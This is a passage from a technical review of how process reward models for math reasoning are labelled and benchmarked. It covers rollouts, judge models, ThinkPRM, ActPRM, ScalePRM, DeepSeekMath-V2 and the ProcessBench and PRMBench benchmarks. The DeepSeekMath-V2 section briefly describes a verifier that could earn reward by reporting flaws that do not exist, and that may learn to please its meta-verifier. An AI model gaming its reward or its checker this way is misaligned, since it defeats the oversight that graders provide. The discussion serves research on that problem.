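Xie and colleagues deal with the two kinds of mistake separately. For wrong steps labelled as correct, they have a language model check whether each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If it did, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the pen problem, a rollout containing "36 − 6 is 30, not 32" would no longer count as evidence for 36 − 6 = 32.

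This correction improved agreement with human labels for all seven completers. For rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 61% to 68% with a judge of the same size and to 71% with a judge twice as large.

The correction can't fix the label of a correct step whose rollouts failed because the problem was hard. To fix these labels, Xie and colleagues train the PRM on the corrected labels, then use it to score every step in the training data. Where the score differs from the label by more than 0.3, they replace the label with the score. They then retrain the PRM and repeat this with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose a correct step has the label 0 because all eight rollouts failed. If the PRM was trained on many similar steps labelled 1, it may score this one 0.9, and the label changes from 0 to 0.9.

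They tested this on 128,000 solutions with about a million steps and eight rollouts per step:

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing self-corrected rollouts | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After repeated relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The best-of-8 figures are averages over four problem sets with a 14-billion-parameter solver. Majority voting scored 75.8%, and the best version only matched it. The improvement in finding errors is much larger. For example, one solution to a problem about the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary labels scored this step 0.89, while the final version scored it 0.36.

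Replacing labels with the PRM's own predictions may not fix consistent errors. If the rollouts consistently mislabel some kind of step, the PRM will learn the mistake and predict the same wrong labels, so they won't be changed. Relabelling may even spread the mistake to steps that had the right label. Xie and colleagues justify the method by saying that little noise remains after the first correction, so when a label and a prediction strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. Their measurements don't support this well, since about three in ten corrected labels still disagreed with the human ones. The higher F1 shows that relabelling helped on balance, but not that it removed the consistent errors.

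### Hard labels or soft labels?

A soft label contains more information than a hard one, so one might expect it to work better. The evidence is mixed:

| Study | Test | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | choosing answers | about the same | about the same |
| Luo and colleagues | classifying steps | 70.1% | 63.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, unfiltered data | ProcessBench F1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
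| Xu and colleagues | ProcessBench F1 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between hard and soft labels depends on how clean the data is. They trained PRMs with each kind of label on 3 million solutions and saw little difference. They then kept only the 1.5 million solutions for which a language model judging the steps agreed with the rollouts about the position of the first error. Both kinds of label gave better results on this filtered data, but hard labels were substantially better than soft ones for choosing answers and for finding errors.

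They argue that noise had hidden the difference. A soft label from eight rollouts is imprecise, and it gives many correct steps a score below 1 only because the solver may fail later. Filtering also brings the hard labels close to labels of correctness, because it keeps only solutions where they match a separate judgment of where the reasoning goes wrong. The soft labels for the same steps still vary with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the solver.

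This doesn't explain why soft labels did better for Luo and colleagues. Their data had no such filter, and a soft label reduces the error when a single lucky rollout succeeds from a wrong step. They also used a small test set of their own. If its labels came from rollouts too, a PRM trained to predict success rates would have an advantage.

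## Replacing the human annotator with a machine

Rollouts show whether a solver can still reach the right answer after a step, but they don't check the step itself. A language model can do that by reading the solution as a human annotator would and writing down where it goes wrong. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. It doesn't have to complete the solution many times, and some versions don't need the correct final answer. The main difficulty is that nobody checks most of its labels, so its mistakes pass into the process reward model (PRM) trained on those labels.

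### What the judge reads and writes

Duan and colleagues print the full instructions for their judge, which follow those of Zhang and colleagues. The judge receives the problem and a solution with numbered paragraphs. It must analyse the paragraphs in order, recalculating where necessary. When it finds an error, it describes the cause, suggests a correction and skips the remaining paragraphs. It ends with the word "Correct" or "Incorrect".

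For solution B of the pen problem, a good judge would mark 3 × 12 = 36 as correct, mark 36 − 6 = 32 as wrong because the result is 30, and stop. The last step it analyzes, step 2, becomes the first-error label. Some researchers also show the judge the correct final answer or a whole reference solution.

Judging takes far fewer tokens than rollouts. Duan and colleagues estimate that their judge writes about 1,920 tokens per solution. Their solutions average 8.8 steps and 625 tokens, and an average rollout is about half as long as a solution, so eight rollouts from every step would take about 22,100 tokens.

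### How a judge's errors differ from rollout noise

A rollout label can be wrong by chance, or because the rest of the problem is too hard or too easy for the solver. A judge model's label doesn't depend on whether the solver can finish the problem, but the judge can overlook a mistake. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions both ways, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The table shows the ProcessBench results of PRMs trained on each set of labels.

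| Part of ProcessBench | Rollout labels: errors located | Rollout labels: flawless solutions passed | Judge labels: errors located | Judge labels: flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.3% | 91.2% | 44.0% | 99.0% |
| MATH | 35.2% | 71.9% | 33.5% | 94.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7% | 41.3% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 12.1% | 54.4% | 22.3% | 95.4% |

The average F1 was 46.5 with judge labels, compared with 40.1 with rollout labels and the 56.5 reported earlier with human labels. With rollout labels, the PRM rejected more than half of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, probably because rollouts often fail after correct steps on hard problems. With judge labels, it rejected very few flawless solutions but also missed most of the errors.

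The judge itself had the same weakness. On the OlympiadBench portion of ProcessBench, it located the first error in only 38.7% of the flawed solutions but passed 92.6% of the flawless ones, according to results reproduced in *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Using a better judge improves the PRM considerably. Duan and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, to label 100,000 solutions to 100,000 different problems. A PRM trained on these labels, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the PRMs in the table, reached an F1 of 67.3, which is also well above the PRM trained on human labels. Duan and colleagues credit the variety of problems, since PRM800K covers only about 12,000. The solutions also came from a different solver, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine's labels were more accurate than people's.

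### PRMs that write out a check

A judge can label a training set once, after which a PRM learns to output scores directly. Alternatively, the PRM can write a critique of each step and then score the step based on that critique. Zheng and colleagues call this a generative PRM in their survey. The score is usually the probability the model gives to a word such as "yes" or "correct" after the critique.

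A PRM that outputs scores directly does a fixed amount of computation per solution, while a generative PRM can do more when accuracy matters by writing several checks and averaging their scores. The generative PRM is slower, but people can read the reasoning it writes.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first tried reasoning models as judges without further training and found them unreliable. Changing a few words of the instructions could change F1 by 3 or 4 points. The models sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. With one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

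*Process Reward Models That Think* fixed most of this with a small amount of training. It used QwQ-32B-Preview to write checks of solutions from PRM800K, and kept a check only if it had the right format, was short enough, and gave every step the same verdict as the human label. Collection stopped at 1,000 checks, which contain about 8,000 step verdicts. Training the largest model on these took less than five hours on a single GPU. The paper calls the result ThinkPRM.

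An ordinary PRM with the same base model as ThinkPRM was trained on about 712,000 labels from PRM800K. ThinkPRM used about 1% as many labels and scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. It also did better outside mathematics, by 8 percentage points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems. The physics test has only 86 questions and the programming test only 200 problems, so the gaps are about seven questions and nine problems.

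The method probably needs more than 8,000 human labels, because that count covers only the checks that passed, and rejecting a check also takes labels. Most of ThinkPRM's ability must come from the reasoning model it started from, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model mathematics.

The human labels still mattered. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a filter that used only final answers. It kept a check if the verdict on the last step matched whether the answer was right. This filter kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 for a larger run of the step-label filter, but the PRM trained on the 128,000 was substantially worse. Solution C shows one reason, because its final answer is correct and the filter would therefore discard a check that rightly rejects the last line and keep one that approves every line.

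A check can match every human label and still rely on bad reasoning, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some such checks may remain. They also found that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, and that after it marks one step as incorrect, it is more likely to mark later steps as incorrect.

She and colleagues use the same kind of filter on a much larger scale. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four analyses for each PRM800K case and kept those whose verdict matched the human label. In each analysis, the model reviews the earlier steps, identifies the current step's purpose and the source of its data, checks that it is consistent with the earlier steps, and verifies the calculation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 289,000 samples reached an F1 of 65.2.

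They then used the rejected analyses in a second round of training with Direct Preference Optimization, which taught the model to prefer analyses that matched the human label over analyses of the same step that didn't. This raised F1 to 70.4 without any new labels. On OlympiadBench, the model located 60.2% of errors, up from 48.6%, but passed 67.8% of flawless solutions, down from 77.3%.

An ordinary PRM trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5, so writing out the analysis seems to get much more from the same human labels. (The results table in *R-PRM* gives that PRM's average as 58.5, but the four scores beside it average 56.5.) R-PRM also uses more computation, though. It averages ten written analyses per step, so scoring a ten-step solution takes 100 analyses.

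### Comparing each step with a reference solution

In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych object that ThinkPRM and R-PRM depend on step labels to select their training data, even though such methods are supposed to produce those labels. Step labels may not exist for a new subject. The objection is fair when the methods are called a replacement for human labels, but weaker when they are used to get more use out of a small set of labels.

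Rizvi and colleagues start from something more widely available, a worked solution to each problem. A language model reads the problem, the reference solution and the solver's solution, and assesses all the steps in one pass. For each step, it does the following:

1. It lists the sentences of the problem, the reference steps and the solver's other steps that bear on the step.
2. It explains whether the step is correct, given those passages.
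3. It outputs a label, with the type of error if there is one.

The two solutions don't have to match line by line. A solver might write (3 × 12 − 6) × 2 = 60 in a single step, which corresponds to three steps of solution A. Another might first price all 36 pens at 72 dollars. No reference step contains 72, but the model can check it against the price in the problem and the solver's earlier count of 36. A judge that accepted only the reference method would reject valid alternatives, a mistake that Uesato and colleagues saw human annotators make when writing corrections.

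The comparison can also reveal the errors in solution C, because its step 36 − 6 = 20 conflicts with the reference step even though the final answers agree.

The process reward model (PRM) improved answer selection only slightly. With Llama-3 8B as both solver and annotator, and 20 samples per problem, combining votes with the PRM's scores gave 24.1% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 23.8% using an outcome reward model (ORM) and 23.4% for majority voting. With 256 samples, the figures were 32.4%, 31.2% and 30.5%. Annotation based on rollouts and tree search used 2.3 times as many tokens as this method.

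SPARE also inherits any mistakes in the reference solutions. Rizvi and colleagues tested it only with clean ones. They expect an error in a reference to affect only the steps aligned with it, but leave testing this to future work.

### Asking the judge only about uncertain solutions

Duan and colleagues reduce the judge's work by skipping solutions that the PRM already seems to handle well. Their system, ActPRM, is a single language model with many small classifiers on top, called heads. The heads start from different random values, and a penalty during training keeps them from drifting far from those values, so they don't all learn the same thing. Each head estimates the probability that a step is correct. If μ is the mean of these estimates and σ is their standard deviation, a step is uncertain when

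max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95 or σ > 0.005

The first condition holds when the average estimate, μ, isn't close to 0 or 1, and the second when the heads disagree. The program checks each step up to and including the first with μ below 0.5. If any of these steps is uncertain, QwQ-32B labels the solution and the PRM trains on it. Otherwise the program drops the solution.

Suppose the heads average 0.98 on the first step of solution B, with a σ of 0.002, and 0.30 on the second, with a σ of 0.020. The second step meets both conditions, so the judge labels the solution. If the heads had averaged 0.02 on that step with a σ of 0.003, the program would have dropped the solution, because the PRM already rated the step as wrong with high confidence.

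In a test on 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched training on the full set while using half the labels. Its F1 was 3.3 points higher than when the same number of solutions was chosen at random. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone. Duan and colleagues then applied the rule to 1,061,763 new solutions and labelled the 563,030 it selected. The final PRM reached an F1 of 75.0, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM and 74.3 for Universal-PRM, whose labels combine four judgments per solution. QwQ-32B, the PRM's teacher, scored 81.6.

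The next table applies their cost formulas, which count the tokens generated for labelling. The second row is a hypothetical case for comparison.

| Labelling method | Solutions | Tokens per solution | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team: rollouts and a judge | 860,000 | 24,000 | 20.7 billion |
| The same solutions with a judge alone | 860,000 | 1,920 | 1.7 billion |
| Universal-PRM | 690,000 | 7,700 | 5.3 billion |
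| ActPRM | 624,000 | 1,920 | 1.2 billion |

ActPRM's labels therefore cost about 6% as much as the Qwen team's. Most of the saving comes from using a judge without rollouts, which alone would have cut the total to 8%, and active selection accounts for the rest. These figures are rough because Duan and colleagues applied averages from their own data to every method and didn't allow for the different costs of tokens from models of different sizes.

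ActPRM's rule misses wrong steps that the model confidently scores as correct. If every head gives 0.97 to a wrong step, the program drops the solution and the PRM never trains on the error. Lightman and colleagues caught such cases by selecting convincing solutions with wrong final answers, but ActPRM doesn't use final answers, so it can't select solutions this way.

### Combining a judge with rollouts

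Before comparing hard and soft labels, Zhang and colleagues applied a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if a judge and the rollouts agree on where the first error is. If all rollouts fail after a correct step on a hard problem, the judge will probably approve the step, and the filter then removes the solution. The filter also removes a solution when the rollouts succeed because the solver repaired an error that the judge flagged.

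The rollouts and the judge agreed on only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions that both had labelled. A PRM trained on those solutions found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs differed little in how well they chose answers. Keeping only the solutions where the labels agreed therefore made up for having fewer than half as many examples, but it didn't clearly improve on using the judge alone, which is far cheaper.

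Xiong and colleagues instead use rollouts to train the judge, StepWiser. It reads the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, writes an analysis, and gives a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches a label derived from rollouts and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes StepWiser more likely to write the kinds of analysis that earn rewards, so nobody has to supply examples of good analyses.

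The labels have to be balanced for this to work. When a step counted as good if any rollout from it succeeded, 70.2% of the labels for one solver were positive, so a judge could earn 70% of the possible reward by approving every step, and early versions tended towards doing so. Xiong and colleagues therefore removed positive examples until there were as many negative examples as positive ones.

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of selected analyses, as ThinkPRM does, reportedly stops improving the judge after a few training steps. Reinforcement learning avoids that limit by drawing new analyses from the current judge. However, the targets still come from rollouts, so the judge learns to predict a solver's success, and the method needs problems with known correct final answers.

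### Labels without reference answers

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated checking in place of the correct answer. Qwen3-32B writes 16 independent checks of each solution, and each step gets the label that most of the checks gave it. The program then randomly picks one check that agrees with the majority on every step to use as a training example. The researchers did this for 64,000 solutions to 8,000 problems. For comparison, they also made checks in simpler ways, and they trained two PRMs on each set of checks, one that outputs only verdicts and one that also writes explanations.

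| How the training checks were made | F1, verdicts only | F1, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Single check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Correct final answer shown to the verifier | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step gave an F1 of 67.5, slightly better than the 66.4 from showing the verifier the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer misleads the verifier, which tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong. Solution C would be at risk of this. But the answer must have helped more often than it misled, because it raised F1 by 2.5 points over a single check without it. The voting result shows that extra computation can substitute for an answer key.

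The PRM that writes explanations did worse here, so writing out a check evidently doesn't always make a PRM better at finding errors. The same PRM did better when Rahman and colleagues used it as a reward for training a solver.

Gadetsky and colleagues go further and train a PRM without human labels, correct answers or written checks. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and use the probabilities a language model gives these signs. Their formula for the position of the first error, described earlier, turns these probabilities into a probability for each possible label, and the label's score is the logarithm of that probability.

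The central idea is to score many solutions together by putting them one after another in the same text with their proposed signs, so that the earlier solutions act as examples for judging the later ones. The PRM proposes a first error for each solution, and reinforcement learning favours sets of proposals with a high joint score.

The PRM located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model scoring each solution separately. That comparison isolates the benefit of joint scoring and training, but the baseline is weak because it reads off probabilities without analysing the steps. The method also retains some human influence in practice, because its training solutions came from PRM800K, whose creators had used final answers to select mostly wrong solutions.

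Unexpectedly, joint scoring could also give a very high score when every solution had the same label, regardless of where the real errors were. A model given five solutions marked wrong at step 2 will readily predict the same mark on the sixth. Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction for this.

### When the checks share a mistake

Agreement is good evidence only if the checks fail in different ways. If each of ScalePRM's 16 checks independently has a 70% chance of detecting an error, a majority of at least nine will detect it 93% of the time. But if the error is subtle and each check has only a 30% chance of detecting it, a majority will do so less than 3% of the time, because voting makes the verifier's most common verdict more likely to be the final one even when that verdict is wrong.

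Voting can reinforce the verifier's own errors, so the labels have to be checked against evidence that doesn't depend on the verifier, such as human labels. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps without seeing the machine labels, and agreed with the step-level vote on 89% of them, compared with 76% for a single check. The higher F1 on ProcessBench is similar evidence, since experts labelled that test. Voting therefore removed more errors than it reinforced, though the human labels still disagreed with the vote on 11% of the steps.

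Rollouts can supply some independent evidence too, because a program compares their answers with the correct one. If a judge and a solver both treat 481 as prime, the judge will approve the step, but the rollouts will usually reach a wrong answer and the consensus filter will remove the solution. The filter helps less with errors that don't affect the final answer. The rollouts then reach the correct answer, and if the judge also misses the error, both methods wrongly label the step as correct.

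Using a different model as the judge might help, but many of these projects take their solver, judge and PRM from the same model family. When one model filled all three roles, ScalePRM's F1 still rose from 61.8 with a single check to 65.1 with voting. This suggests that many of a model's errors are random enough for voting to remove, even when it checks its own work.

### Labels from symbolic puzzles

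A formal logic program, or prover, doesn't make the same mistakes as a language model. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) use a prover to make solutions with known errors, by generating a correct chain of logical steps and corrupting one. For example, after "if the shop is open, the lights are on" and "the lights are on", the corrupted step might be "therefore the shop is open".

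In most cases, the prover then confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. For errors such as a reversed rule, the program checks the structure of the step instead, because the conclusion could happen to be true. The program recalculates the later steps as if the corrupted one were right, so the solution goes wrong at a known point but remains coherent. Finally, Chi and Wang translate the chains into ordinary language.

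These labels helped in logic but transferred poorly to mathematics. When choosing among eight solutions to logic problems, the PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.1%, against 52.8% for the base model. On ProcessBench, the base model had an average F1 of 4.1, which rose to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The increase shows that some of the skill carries over, but even Math-Shepherd scores 31.5. One likely reason for the poor transfer is that the errors in the training data come from a fixed set of templates, while solvers make mathematical errors that no template covers, such as applying a theorem outside its conditions.

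The puzzles also give an exact test of judges. On 100 of them, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but identified the first error in only 82.5% of the solutions. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. A judge can therefore classify most steps correctly and still often mislabel the first error.

### Grading proofs

A proof usually has no final answer to compare, so neither outcome labels nor rollouts are available. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof verifier, starting with grades from human experts. The verifier gives one grade to a whole proof, so it isn't strictly a PRM, but it must also list the problems it finds in the reasoning.

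The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, and had a language model write and repeatedly revise its attempts. Experts graded a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis and a grade. If the expert's grade is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the reward is

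1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

provided that the output has the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while reporting a problem that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, using the same scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on these grades to assess whether the reported problems are real and justify the verifier's grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

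Here are some examples for a proof that the experts graded 0.5, with invented scores from the meta-verifier:

| Verifier's output | Reward from the grade | Meta-verifier's score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0.5, with the real gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grade 0.5, with an imaginary gap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade 0, with the real gap described as fatal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the increase may come from learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

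As the solver improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading of new proofs. The verifier writes many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem several times. If it confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. This procedure entirely replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training, and they say its grades agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

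This rule handles subtle errors better than a majority vote does. Suppose again that each analysis has a 30% chance of catching an error. At least two of 16 analyses will catch it 97% of the time, which meets a threshold of two if the meta-verifier confirms their reports. Shao and colleagues justify the method by arguing that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding it, which is plausible because the meta-verifier is told where to look. The method doesn't help with an error that no analysis reports or that the meta-verifier wrongly dismisses, and in the final system the same model writes the analyses and checks them.

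The best independent evidence comes from experts who graded the highest-scoring proofs for the 24 problems in three competitions. They accepted 20 proofs in full, each of which had passed all 64 of the model's checks. For the problems it didn't fully solve, the model could usually identify the real flaws in its proofs.

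## Testing whether a model recognises good steps

Researchers mostly test process reward models (PRMs) with best-of-N, which measures how often the solution a PRM picks from N candidates has the right final answer, and ProcessBench, which measures how well it finds the first wrong step. A PRM can do well on one test and badly on the other, and in one comparison the two tests ranked three PRMs in opposite orders.

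### How the same PRM can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose a solver has written only solutions B and C to the pen problem. Only C reaches the right answer, because its two errors cancel. A PRM that finds no errors in C will choose it over B, which counts as a success in best-of-N. On ProcessBench, the same PRM fails on C, because it should have identified step 2 as the first error.

Now suppose another PRM detects the false subtraction in solutions B and C and gives both a low score. It judges both correctly on ProcessBench, but its scores give no good basis for choosing C over B, so it picks the right answer only about half the time. If solution A were also among the samples, this PRM would choose A and still get the right answer. Strict checking therefore hurts best-of-N only when every sampled solution with the right answer is flawed, which is more likely on hard problems and with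 few samples.

### Three sources of labels

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared three PRMs built from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on labels from rollouts, a machine judge and people, respectively. In the best-of-8 test, the PRMs chose among solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to problems from seven test sets. A solution's score was the product of its step scores.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
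|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Machine judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Majority voting, no reward model | none | 66.2% | not applicable |

The two tests rank the three PRMs in opposite orders. The F1 scores span 16 points, but the best-of-8 results are within one point of each other, and majority voting beat all three PRMs. The PRMs could have scored much higher on best-of-8, since at least one of the eight samples was correct for 74.7% of the problems.

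About 70% of the one-point gap between rollout labels and human labels comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level questions that has the same weight in the average as every other test set. The PRM trained on rollout labels scored 41.9% on it and the one trained on human labels scored 37.1%, a difference of 13 questions. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on human labels did slightly better, at 44.0% against 43.6%.

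The rule for combining step scores matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues tried three rules on two PRMs with the same base model, one trained on the human labels in PRM800K and the other on the rollout labels in the Math-Shepherd dataset. The PRM trained on human labels did better with the product of the step scores (64.9% to 64.3%) and with the minimum (65.6% to 64.9%), but the one trained on rollout labels did better with the score of the last step (65.4% to 64.7%). Because the gap is small and its direction depends on the rule, it is little evidence about which labels are better for choosing answers.

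The F1 gap is much larger, but the human and machine datasets differ in more than their labels. A solver based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while Qwen models wrote the others. The Qwen solutions are probably more like those in the best-of-8 test, which may have helped the PRMs trained on them. The sample counts are also hard to compare, because PRM800K yielded 264,000 samples from only about 100,000 solutions. But a smaller dataset can't explain why the PRM trained on human labels was better at finding errors.

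The comparison between rollouts and the judge avoids these problems because both labelled the same solutions. The judge's labels raised F1 by 6.4 points and lowered best-of-8 accuracy by 0.6 points. The F1 gain is solid evidence that judge labels are better for finding errors, but the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that they are worse for choosing answers.

### Do PRMs judge the steps or the answer?

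Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer despite flawed steps. They checked a random sample of the solver's correct-answer solutions by hand and found errors in a substantial share, especially on hard problems. Best-of-N counts these solutions as correct, so a PRM that scores them highly can outperform one that scores them low and selects a wrong answer instead.

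They also tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but at least one wrong step. Math-Shepherd located the error in 14% of these solutions, and the PRM trained on PRM800K in 33%. The Qwen team's final PRMs, trained on labels that rollouts and a judge agreed on, located it in 56% (7 billion parameters) and 66% (72 billion).

A low percentage doesn't prove that the correct answer caused the PRM to miss errors, because the PRM might also miss them when the answer is wrong. For a fairer check, the next table compares flawed solutions that reach the correct answer with flawed solutions that don't, using the MATH part of ProcessBench. Its figures are calculated from two sets of published results, assuming that Zhang and colleagues used the same cut-offs in both.

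| PRM | Error found when the answer is wrong (500 solutions) | Error found when the answer is right (94 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base model, Math-Shepherd labels | 21% | 10% |
| Qwen base model, PRM800K labels | 48% | 50% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68% | 68% |

The first two PRMs share a base model, but one was trained on rollout labels and the other on human labels. The PRM trained on rollout labels found errors only half as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong, while the one trained on human labels found them about as often in both cases. The first PRM probably bases its scores partly on the final answer. If errors that don't change the answer were just harder to spot, the second PRM should have found fewer of them too.

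Zhang and colleagues found another sign of this in where PRMs give their lowest step score. That score has the most influence on the overall result, whether a program multiplies the step scores or takes their minimum. Four PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They were Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM, an implicit PRM trained on outcome labels. The percentage was much lower for the Qwen team's own PRMs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimising PRMs for best-of-N makes them more like outcome reward models (ORMs).

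The pattern is real, but it is less certain that tuning for best-of-N causes it. A perfect estimate of value would also be lowest at the end of every solution with a wrong answer, as it was for solution B. Math-Shepherd and EurusPRM learned from final answers, so the pattern could come from their labels instead. The paper does not compare the same PRM before and after tuning for best-of-N, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

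### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench in 2024 from ordinary model-written solutions. They had twelve Qwen and Llama models solve problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They then picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 400 in total for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the other sets.

Some solvers split their work into tiny fragments and others into long paragraphs. The researchers therefore removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide each solution into logically complete steps. The model also changed the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, so the researchers dropped any solution whose final answer had changed. Experts then marked the first error, counting wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors.

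The test has equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so 1,700 of its 2,221 flawed solutions have a wrong final answer. A PRM still has to find the faulty step in these, but it can score fairly high without being good at detecting flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

The next table compares PRMs with critics, which are general language models prompted to review a solution step by step. Zhang and colleagues reported the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scores a month after the other scores.

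| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Trained on PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
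| GPT-4o | critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues found that the best critics beat every PRM available in December 2024. They think this is because a critic can reason at length before giving its verdict, while these PRMs output a score immediately. Not all critics did well, though, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 5.1. The Qwen team's PRMs later overtook the open critics, including QwQ-32B-Preview, which has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller PRM. o1-mini still scored well above both the Qwen PRMs and the open critics.

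### PRMBench

ProcessBench doesn't record what kind of error a solution contains. To find out which kinds PRMs miss, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of error. PRMBench has 6,216 cases, with labels on 83,456 steps.

The cases fall into nine categories in three groups:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
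- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a domain where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtle traps, and also includes several correct solutions to the same problem, which a PRM should pass.

Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so up to 8% may have unreliable labels. The overall score is a weighted sum of two ordinary F1 scores, one for recognising wrong steps and one for recognising right steps. Song and colleagues chose the weights to spread the models' scores as far apart as possible. Random guessing gets an overall score of 50. Overall scores aren't comparable with F1 on ProcessBench.

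| Model | Overall | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8 | 81.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking (critic) | 68.8 | 66.2 | 71.8 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 54.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 66.8 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 52.1 | 71.0 | 75.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.0 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 60.7 |

Here the best PRM does almost as well as the best critic overall and slightly better on soundness, but it is close to chance on simplicity. The low simplicity score is probably due more to how a fault is defined than to a lack of skill. "36 is a perfect square" is redundant in the pen problem, but it is true, and training a PRM to find incorrect steps doesn't teach it to give a true step a low score. Critics may have had an advantage because a prompt can explain what counts as a fault.

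The average sensitivity score can also mislead, because a model that approves every step gets full marks in the category with several correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 77.0, but it scored 99.4 in that category and only 60.3 on missing conditions.

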